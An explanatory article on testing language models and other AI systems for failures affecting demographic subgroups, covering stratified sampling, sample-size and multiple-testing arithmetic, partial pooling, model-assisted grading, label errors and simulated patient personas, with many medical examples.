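# Testing Language Models by Demographic Group: Stratified Evaluation and the Evidence on Subgroup Failures

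## What a subgroup failure is and how an average hides it

A language model has a subgroup failure when it does well on a test overall but badly for one group of people within it. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patient cases. The model gets 92% right of the 900 cases from patients under 65, but 70% of the 100 cases from patients aged 65 or over. That is 828 plus 70 correct answers, for an overall score of 89.8%. The model's error rate is 30% for older patients and 8% for younger ones, but its overall score is only 2.2 points below the 92% it would have scored if it had done as well for older patients as for younger ones.

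An overall score is an average of each group's score, weighted by the group's share of the cases. If a group supplies a tenth of the cases and scores 22 points below everyone else, it lowers the overall score by only 2.2 points. If it supplies a hundredth, the drop is 0.22 points. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which a system scores 90% on a test of 100 cases by getting all 90 from one group right and all 10 from another group wrong.

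An average can also hide differences between models. A second model that was right for 90% of younger patients and 88% of older ones would also score 89.8%. A hospital that saw only the two totals would have no reason to prefer the second model, even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes on older patients.

### The basic terms

A subgroup is a set of people who share an attribute such as age, sex, race, language or income. An intersectional subgroup combines two or more attributes, such as women over 65. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's score for each group as well as the overall average. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), the standard method is to divide the test data by group and calculate each group's score and margin of error separately, which is difficult when intersectional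 groups are small.

An evaluator can split any test set this way after the fact, but a group may then have too few cases to score separately, such as only eleven older patients. A stratified test set avoids this problem because the evaluator chooses the groups in advance and draws enough cases from each.

An evaluator builds a distribution-matched test set by drawing or reweighting cases so that their mix matches a stated population or makes two groups comparable. The model in the example scores 89.8% for a clinic where one patient in ten is 65 or over. For a clinic where half the patients are 65 or over, the same two group scores average 81%, so each figure is correct only for its own clinic.

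A standalone prompt is a single question, usually written by an evaluator, with no surrounding conversation and no information about who is asking.

### Gender Shades and the move to language models

Medical researchers reported results by group before AI researchers did. Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Face-recognition researchers began comparing groups in the early 2000s, and *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) later made the practice famous in AI. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female".

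Existing face datasets were of little use for this. In one US government benchmark of 500 public figures, IJB-A, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the total, or about 22 people. So the two researchers built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. Overall, the products got between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces right. The error rates by group looked like this:

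| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ row is a good reason to look at intersectional subgroups. The product's error rate for darker-skinned people was 16.5% overall, but it almost never failed on darker-skinned men and failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women. The average also depends on the mix of faces in the test set. With IJB-A's mix, IBM's four error rates would average about 5% instead of 12%.

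Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison within South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and there were plenty of people of both skin types. They ran this check because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones, and photo quality might have explained the pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in the South African comparison were on darker-skinned women. The cause is less settled, and they say darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

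*Gender Shades* pushed the three companies to address the disparities, and others tried to make its method routine. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard document to accompany a model, reporting its scores by group and by combinations of groups. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal included sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic-language detector, so the practice covered text almost from the start. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) cited *Gender Shades* among their reasons for recruiting 23,404 people across 22 demographic groups to compare 28 chat models.

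This method is harder to apply to chat models than to face classifiers. Each photograph given to a face classifier has one right answer and shows the attributes being tested. A chat model gives paragraphs of advice, often where there is no single right answer, and the conversation may never reveal the user's age or race. Saying that a chat model works worse for a group can therefore mean several different things.

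### Performance gaps, treatment differences and preference differences

A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often the model is right. For example, *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real emergency department records and found that every system's accuracy at naming the diagnosis fell steadily with patient age.

A treatment difference occurs when a model makes different recommendations for people whose cases are otherwise identical. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended advanced scans more often when the patient had a high income, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Treatment differences can be tiny. In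 *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, three newer models changed some of their advice on dental X-rays when the race or sex label changed, but the largest shift on any rating scale was under 6% of one step.

A preference difference means groups like different answers. In *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis compared answers from ChatGPT and neurologists without knowing which was which. College graduates chose ChatGPT's answers about 13% less often than people with a high school education.

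A model can make different decisions for two groups and still be equally accurate for both, though people often confuse these two findings. Suppose 50 of 100 patients need a scan. When the patients are labeled "rich," the model orders scans for all 50 and for 10 who don't need one. When they are labeled "poor," it orders only 40 scans, all of them needed, so 10 patients go without a scan they need. Accuracy is 90% with either label, so there is no performance gap.

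A performance gap can also exist without a treatment difference. The words "aged 80" could have no effect on a model's answers, and the model could still do badly on 80-year-olds if they tend to have several illnesses and it handles such cases badly. Swapping the age on an otherwise identical case would not reveal this. Finding a performance gap requires real or realistic cases from each group and a reliable answer key. Pairs of cases that differ only in the label are enough to find a treatment difference, though without an answer key nobody can tell which of the two recommendations was better.

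A difference in preferences between groups is weak evidence of a subgroup failure. Petrova and colleagues found that one model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The gap may reflect taste or the topics each group raised, since participants picked their own. It does not show that the model was wrong more often for older people.

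### What a standalone prompt leaves out

Standalone prompts are attractive for all this work because they are easy to write and score, but they leave out much of what makes one group's experience of a model different from another's.

A list of standalone questions omits the mix of cases that a group brings, because it contains whatever mix its author chose. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients in Northern California who had one of three dangerous conditions. Women made up 60.5% of the patients with bleeding around the brain, but only 29.1% of those with a severe type of heart attack. A model that is weak on brain bleeds and strong on heart attacks would therefore fail a larger share of the women than of the men in that population, even if a patient's sex had no effect on its answers.

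Medical test questions also tend to leave out how members of a group write, because they usually sound like a doctor. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one focused on money and work troubles and the other on family and tradition. Twelve open models were 9.6 percentage points less accurate on the patient versions. In one case, the clinical text had "no hallucinations", while the patient spoke of not seeing phantoms or spirits. Given the patient's wording, eight of eleven models chose a form of dementia whose hallmark is visual hallucinations. The patient and clinical versions were generated with different settings, so the paper does not attribute the drop in accuracy to wording alone.

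Test prompts can also leave out people's circumstances. A prompt about "a 54-year-old Black woman with back pain" gives her age, race and sex, but not whether she has insurance or anyone to drive her to a hospital. Finding no disparity with such prompts does not rule one out when those details are included. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no racial or sex disparity across 24 model configurations, using single prompts and short answers. It lists dialect, stigmatising language, insurance status and notes of realistic length as factors that could still bring out a disparity.

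A standalone prompt also leaves out the back-and-forth between user and model. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) examined the assumptions behind one medical test of this kind in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Doctors wrote the questions, each question contained everything the model needed, and the model's answer counted as the final decision. Real patients forget things, misreport them, and make their own decisions afterwards, which helps explain why models named the right condition in 95% of standalone cases but the figure fell to 34% when members of the public used them. Accuracy may well fall more for some groups than for others, but a test without users can't measure that.

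### Triage and its urgency scales

Much of the medical evidence concerns triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Sax and colleagues note that more than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I, for the most critically ill, to level V, for people who need the least care. The Manchester, Australasian and Canadian scales also have five levels. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* (Tsiftsis, Tasioulis and Bampalis, 2025) reports that on the Canadian scale, a doctor should see a level II patient within 15 minutes, a level III patient within 30 and a level V patient within 120. Tests of chatbots for the public may use fewer levels. In the ChatGPT Health study described in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, physicians rated each case as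 non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means the opposite. Over-triage fills treatment rooms with people who could have waited, while under-triage can leave a critically ill person in the waiting room. Sax and colleagues found that, among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, those who were under-triaged waited about an hour longer for admission or transfer. For the heart attack patients, under-triage made almost no difference to the first tests, probably because those hospitals give nearly everyone with suspicious symptoms a heart tracing within minutes.

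A single triage accuracy figure for each group isn't enough, because under-triage and over-triage do such different harm. Two groups can have the same share of correct ratings while one group's errors are mostly under-triage. Human triage is also far from perfect. Tsiftsis and colleagues put the accuracy of the main five-level systems at between 56% and 87%.

Urgency levels can serve as the groups in a stratified test. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* drew on 251,401 emergency visits to build 10,000 pairs of patients with different urgency levels, balanced across the ten possible pairings of five levels. The model correctly picked the sicker patient from the doctor's notes in 89% of pairs. Because real patients don't arrive in such even proportions, the researchers also weighted the ten scores by how common each pairing was among all the visits, to estimate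 accuracy for that hospital population. The same two steps, balancing the sample and then weighting the scores, work for age bands or languages.

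## How to build a stratified test set and how many cases each group needs

To build a stratified test set, the evaluator first decides who will use the model and for what. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example wants its model to rate how urgently adults need care when they arrive at the emergency department. The population is every adult who arrived there in the past year, for example, and the test cases should come from that list rather than from exam questions. Next, the evaluator chooses the groups, decides how many cases to draw from each, scores the model's answers, estimates how uncertain each score is, and reports the results.

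### Choosing groups and drawing cases

Each attribute added to the stratification leaves fewer cases in each group. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and colleagues used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories produced 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients.

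Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that finer groups are informative only when each has enough data to support an estimate. They also warn against averaging overlapping groups. For example, an average of "women" and "people over 65" would count older women twice and leave out younger men.

A sensible compromise is to choose a few groups in advance, based on known risks or earlier failures, and give each enough cases for a proper comparison. The evaluator can still look at finer groups, but should treat any findings there as tentative until checked with new cases.

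The cases within each group should be drawn at random from the population. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They simulated a biased sample using PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated chat models' responses from 1 to 100. Responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest, much as companies often choose which conversations to review based on complaints and flags. The estimates of average satisfaction were wrong even with larger samples, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

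Selection can also distort comparisons between groups. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), these comparisons may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. Planning the sample's makeup doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, researchers tested software that looks for social circumstances affecting health in clinical notes. They aimed for a sample that was 50% Black patients but ended up with 22.7%, partly because fewer Black patients answered the research survey.

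### Dividing a fixed number of cases between groups

The hospital's 1,000 cases included 100 patients aged 65 or over, and the model was right for 70% of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the older patients, this is about 9 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. For the 900 younger patients, at 92%, the margin is only 1.8 points. Because n is under a square root, halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

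The hospital used proportional allocation, which means that each group's share of the test set matches its share of the population. Equal allocation gives every group the same number of cases. Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more cases to groups that are larger or have more variable results. Each group's number is proportional to its population share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)). If the true accuracies are 92% and 70%, 1,000 cases give these margins:

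| Allocation | Younger patients | Older patients | Margin on overall score | Margin on older patients' score | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | ±1.8 | ±9.0 | ±9.2 |
| Neyman | 842 | 158 | ±1.8 | ±7.1 | ±7.4 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | ±2.2 | ±4.0 | ±4.7 |

Neyman allocation gives the smallest possible margin on the overall score, but in this example it beats proportional allocation by only 0.03 points. It also requires a guess at each group's accuracy before the test. Proportional allocation is therefore a good default for an overall estimate.

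A test set with few older patients is a poor choice for comparing groups, because nearly all the uncertainty about the gap comes from the small number of older patients. Splitting the cases equally between younger and older patients halves the margin of error on the gap and adds only 0.4 points to the margin on the overall score. The best split for measuring the gap would be about 370 younger and 630 older patients, but its margin would be less than 0.2 points smaller than that of an equal split.

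If the test set is split equally, the evaluator has to weight the two group scores by 0.9 and 0.1, the groups' shares of the hospital's patients, to get the hospital's overall score.

Putting more cases from a small group in the test set leaves fewer for training if both sets come from the same data. The test set in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* included about 40% of Black and white participants but all of the Asian participants. This provided 3,584 examinations of Asian participants for testing, instead of the roughly 1,400 that a 40% share would have given. But the model was trained without any Asian participants, so its score for them shows how well it works on a group absent from its training data.

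### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 85% of another. An evaluator needs about 680 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a test at the 5% significance level. The 80% is the test's power, and the 5% is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real gap. The number comes from an approximate formula:

n per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

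The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Dividing by the square of the gap makes small gaps very expensive to detect:

| True accuracies | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 92% and 70% | about 50 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |

An error rate can be estimated only from cases where that error is possible, and these may be much fewer than the total. For example, if 200 older patients include 30 emergencies and the model under-triages three of those, the under-triage rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. An evaluator who cares most about under-triage should therefore include extra emergencies from each group.

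A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small. Herlihy and colleagues tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They detected no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who did return. But the uncertainty intervals were so wide that they considered the samples too small to be conclusive and did not treat the result as evidence of equal performance.

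A model can also score well on a very small group by luck. The usual margin-of-error formula misses this when the model scores 100%, because it gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation shows that a model with four correct answers out of four could plausibly have a true accuracy as low as 40%.

In *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, Saquand, Naderalvojoud and colleagues (2026) tested a model on the notes of 106 patients. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed symptoms and false alarms, was 0.63 for white patients and 1.00 for Black patients. The article doesn't give the number of Black patients in the test set, but they made up 67 of the 1,753 people in the whole study. A test set with the same proportion would include about four.

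The model also scored 1.00 for patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, and for patients whose ethnicity was "other". The same arithmetic suggests there were about four patients on Medicaid and perhaps one of "other" ethnicity. The differences by race were not statistically significant, so the perfect score for Black patients is not evidence that the model works better for them.

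### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real gap. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests and none of the groups really differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count, and the chance of any false alarm returns to about 5%. Telling 90% from 85% at this stricter level takes about 1,300 cases per group instead of 680.

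Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real gaps. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose five groups give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.30:

- 0.004 is below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, so it passes.
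- 0.011 is below 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, so it passes.
- 0.02 is above 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167, so it fails and the procedure stops.

Two gaps are therefore significant under Holm's method, compared with one under Bonferroni and four with no correction. For a broad first search, some evaluators prefer the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

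Published studies differ in whether they correct for multiple tests. Saquand and colleagues tested nine patient characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests and found significant differences for two (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04). A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would require a p-value below 0.0056, so neither difference would remain significant.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* covers 108 comparisons by race for text-only models alone. Even if race made no difference, about five would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The text-only results include four differences between racial groups of men with p-values from 0.02 to 0.04, all far above the 0.0005 that a Bonferroni correction would require.

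A large gap between groups can remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* reports that a model for detecting obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays caught 43% of cases among Asian patients and 75% among white patients (p < 0.001 after Holm's correction). The comparison between Black and white patients was inconclusive on every measure because there were only 107 examinations of Black patients.

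### When several answers come from one case or one person

All of these sample sizes assume that the answers are independent, but many tests violate that assumption by reusing cases. Suppose an evaluator writes 60 cases and gives the model 16 versions of each, eight with a male patient and eight with a female patient. The model gives 960 answers, but a hard case is probably hard in every version, so the answers to it tend to be right or wrong together.

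The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the answers. For m answers per case that correlate at ρ, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 16 answers per case and a correlation of 0.9, it is 1 + 15 × 0.9 = 14.5, so the 960 answers carry as much information about the model's overall accuracy as about 66 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the true margin of error is about 11 points. An evaluator who treated all 960 answers as independent would report a margin of 2.9 points.

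Comparisons within a case are still precise. A case's difficulty affects its male and female versions alike, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. With the same correlation of 0.9, the margin on the difference between male and female versions is about 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 points if the evaluator used 480 cases for men and a separate 480 for women.

Identity swaps can therefore detect small treatment differences with few cases, although they measure the model's accuracy only roughly. The 1.8-point margin assumes that changing the patient's sex has a similar effect in every case. If the effect is large in some cases and absent in others, 60 cases may be too few to show how often it occurs in general.

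The same problem arises when one person supplies many recordings or notes. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a test of five speech recognition systems that used 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found that race and sex interacted, meaning the error rates for the four combinations couldn't be explained by adding a race effect to a sex effect. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, but the separate differences by race and by sex remained.

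Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) had an extreme version of this problem in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*. They trained Llama models to find symptoms in clinical notes, and one of their two test sets had 105 notes from six surgical patients. They report that the surgical data included one Asian patient and two Black patients, so a score for Asian patients there measures how well the model reads one person's records, however many notes that person has.

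Thakkar and colleagues describe their comparisons between groups as exploratory. They estimated confidence intervals by resampling notes, and they acknowledge that the intervals may be too narrow because each patient supplied 10 to 15 notes. Resampling patients instead of notes avoids this problem, but no method can estimate how much patients vary within a group that has only one patient.

### Estimating groups that have only a few cases

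An evaluator with six Hispanic women over 80 could leave them out, merge them into a larger group such as "other", or report a score that is mostly noise. Partial pooling is an alternative that combines the group's own score with information from everyone else. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

m + w(z − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here z is the group's score, m is the average across groups, n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ² is the variance of true accuracy between groups. The weight w is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a very small one.

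Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and groups typically differ from it by about 5 points. If a group of six patients scores 50%, that score gets a weight of about 0.09, so the group's pooled estimate is 77%. For a group of 600 with the same score, the weight would be about 0.9 and the estimate would be 53%.

Herlihy and colleagues use regression to pool information more selectively. Their model predicts each group's score from its age band, sex and race, with a separate term for each of the 32 combinations of the three. It also uses seven other features, such as how often the group's patients had recently been in hospital. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

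They fit the model with the lasso, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, giving more weight to larger groups, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. With no penalty, the method reproduces each group's raw score, and as the penalty becomes very large, it gives every group the same score. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

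They tested the method on hospital records by treating 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so that they knew every group's true score. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions and compared each method's estimates with the true scores. The regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler forms of partial pooling were about as accurate, but the regression did slightly better on small groups and had a ready method for calculating confidence intervals.

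The main objection to pooling is that it can hide the failures an evaluator is looking for. In the six-patient example, the model's true accuracy might be only 50%, but the pooled estimate of 77% would look unremarkable. Pooling reduces the overall estimation error across groups by pulling unusual groups towards the average. In the speech data, the regression lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, the group with the highest rate. Reports should therefore show the raw score and the number of people beside any pooled estimate, and a worrying raw score is a good reason to collect more cases.

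### Combining human grades with model grades

Chat models' answers often need a human expert to grade them, so the cost of grading can limit the size of each group. A second model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its grades may be wrong. In prediction-powered inference, the second model grades every answer and a human grades a random sample of them. The evaluator then corrects the second model's average grade by the average difference between the human and model grades on that sample.

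Suppose a grading model passes 84% of 2,000 answers given to older patients. A doctor grades 100 of them and passes 78, while the grading model passes 85 of the same 100. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 77%. If the two graders disagreed on 13 of the 100 answers, the margin of error would be about 7 points, compared with 8 for the doctor's grades alone. A grading model that agreed with the doctor more often would reduce the margin further.

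Kawano and colleagues combined this method with partial pooling. In one experiment, they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using a tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. Instead of a grading model's scores, they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. This reduced the typical error from 8.2 points with raw scores to 5.9. When they used a single weak model's results instead, the basic correction raised the error to about 10.5 points. Adjusting the weight given to the predictions prevented this increase.

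In the other experiment, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model predicted users' satisfaction ratings in PRISM. The best method also used features of the conversation, such as response length. For the quarter of categories with the least precise raw estimates, this method narrowed the average confidence interval from 15 points to 7 on the 100-point scale.

Pooling alone helped a lot with the diabetes data but hardly at all in the phi-4 experiment. This is probably because a model's accuracy varies widely between types of task, so the average across tasks is a poor estimate of its accuracy on any one of them. Pooling should work better for demographic groups whose true scores are fairly close together, but Kawano and colleagues didn't test demographic groups, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

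Each group still needs some human grades of its own. If a grading model marks down answers written in simple English, a correction estimated from other groups' answers won't fix the error. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) introduces a method that uses related groups to learn how model grades relate to human ones, but still makes a separate correction within each group.

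### What happens when an evaluator shortens a benchmark

Evaluators also save money by running fewer questions. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, examined whether this changes the conclusions. They gave three open models 2,000 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and 1,998 from BBQ-V, a version with images. The groups in these tests are the people described in the questions, not the models' users. They then repeated the test on five different selections of half the questions and five of about an eighth.

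Average accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the full result for every model when half the questions were kept. Results depended much more on which questions were kept when only an eighth remained. On BBQ-V, the model Qwen3-VL scored 92.2% on the full set and averaged 91.8% with an eighth of the questions, but the standard deviation between selections was 2.9 points, compared with 0.8 with half. Results varied more with an eighth of the questions in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and three measures.

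Much of this is ordinary sampling error, because random draws of an eighth should vary about 2.6 times as much as random draws of a half. The problem is worse for individual groups. The 2,000 BBQ questions include about 180 for each category, such as age or religion, so an eighth of them leaves about 23 per category. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error on 23 questions is about 12 points. Some narrower demographic groups were missing from a half-length selection, even though the researchers had balanced it by category.

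El Kady and colleagues also compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points in five of six settings. Google's Gemma 4 lost 14.4 points on BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer, but none on questions that didn't. The researchers label their breakdown by category exploratory, and they did not correct for its 33 comparisons. They recommend fixing the selection of questions in advance, checking it against the full benchmark on every measure that matters, and using the full benchmark for final claims.

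### Reporting the results

For each group, a report should give the score, its confidence interval, the number of people and the number of answers. Without these details, a reader can't tell a perfect score on four patients from one on 400. The report should also state how the evaluator drew the cases, which groups they chose in advance, how many comparisons they made and how they corrected for that number.

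Some groups will be too small to score, and the report should list them with their sizes. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* had models imitate patients of different ages, races and education levels, then compared the results with real people's answers. It left out the comparisons by age and race because some groups were too small, and it reported that only six respondents were 55 or older.

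## Where group labels come from, and how to find failing groups nobody named

To score a model on older patients or Spanish speakers, an evaluator has to know who belongs to each group. Group labels come from four main sources: people's own answers about themselves, administrative records, guesses from names or addresses, and simulated users whose identity the evaluator chooses.

### Four sources of labels

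Self-report is usually the best source for race, gender or education, but it leaves gaps. In the survey for *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, one of the 99 participants skipped the education question and ten chose more than one ethnicity. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who answer.

Administrative records, such as hospital registration files, cover nearly everyone without a new survey. They are usually reliable for age but less so for race or language, because a clerk may guess from a patient's appearance or never update an old entry.

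An evaluator can use a person's name and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are Black and 30% are white. One in 10,000 Black people in the country lives in a certain neighbourhood, compared with four in 10,000 white people. For a resident with that surname, the relative weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for being Black and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for being white, so the probability of being Black is 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 37%. An evaluator who labels all such residents white would mislabel about 37% of them. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. OpenAI has used names as a stand-in for gender and race when studying ChatGPT.

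The error rate of each of these three sources depends on the attribute, the country and how staff collected the data. An evaluator can estimate the error in records or inferred labels by asking a random sample of the people in the data which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the labels.

Simulated users have the opposite problem. Their labels are correct by design, but they may not behave like the people they represent.

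Developers often have no demographic labels for their real users. Institutions may never have collected them, people may decline to provide them, or the records may be inconsistent (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*). Privacy is a major reason labels are missing. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bans processing data on race, religion or health unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Detailed labels can also identify people, for example when a hospital has only six Hispanic women over 80 among its patients. Developers can infer labels from names without asking anyone, but this creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to share it.

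### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The groups are the same size, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. The people labelled A are then 90% A and 10% B, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%. Accuracy for the people labelled B is 81%, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of the true 10.

In general, the measured gap is

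true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the same share for B. Here that is 10 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 8.

The smaller gap also takes more cases to detect: about 310 per group instead of 200, by the sample-size formula in the previous section.

Label errors distort a comparison between groups far more when one group is small. In the earlier hospital example, 100 of the 1,000 patients were 65 or over, and the model was right for 70% of them and 92% of younger patients. If a tenth of the labels in each group were wrong, the group labelled "older" would contain 90 older patients and 90 younger ones. The model's accuracy for that group would appear to be 81%, and the measured gap would shrink from 22 points to about 11.

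An evaluator who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by (a + b − 1) to get the true gap, though this widens the margin of error by the same factor. The correction also assumes that label errors are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, which may not hold when labels are based on names. Immigrants' grandchildren may be more likely than recent immigrants to have names that hide their background, and also more likely to write in the kind of English that models handle well. The correctly labeled people would then be the ones the model serves worst, and the correction would exaggerate the gap.

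### Whether simulated patients answer like real people

A developer without demographically labelled users can instruct a model to play, for example, a 65-year-old woman with little education, and use the model's answers or questions as test data. Several 2026 studies compared such personas with real people.

The discharge-summary study used four real hospital summaries, one for each combination of short or long and simple or difficult. The 99 participants, members of the public recruited online, each read three summaries and answered ten questions per summary. Eight questions were factual, such as whether they knew their diagnosis, and two asked how clear or difficult the summary was. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing personas that varied in education level, gender and other characteristics. Each model answered each question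 ten times per persona.

The researchers put the answer options in order and counted the steps between the model's most common answer and the real group's. On the factual questions, all four models were closer to people with a college degree than to those without one, but only by 0.03 to 0.19 steps on average.

On the two questions about clarity and difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by an average of 0.75 steps for people with degrees and 1.63 for people without. To see how much of this could be noise, the researchers randomly split the real participants in each group in half. The two halves of the group without degrees differed by only about 0.4 steps.

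Sonnet's less educated personas rated the summaries as less clear than real people did. For three of the four summaries, real participants without degrees most often said the summary was very clear. The two education groups also had the same most common answer on 33 of the 40 questions, so there was little difference for a persona to reproduce.

Sonnet also overestimated what people could find in the text. On several factual questions about three of the summaries, it nearly always answered that the information was there, while 54% to 87% of people said it wasn't provided or that they didn't know. The models had to reply with a single letter, which may have contributed to this. But when two models could reason first about how clear one summary was, neither ever chose either of the two less favourable options, which people chose 23% of the time.

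This small study used four documents and reported no confidence intervals for the differences between groups. Sonnet's education gap comes from eight comparisons, and the participants weren't patients. But the findings are consistent with larger surveys of values.

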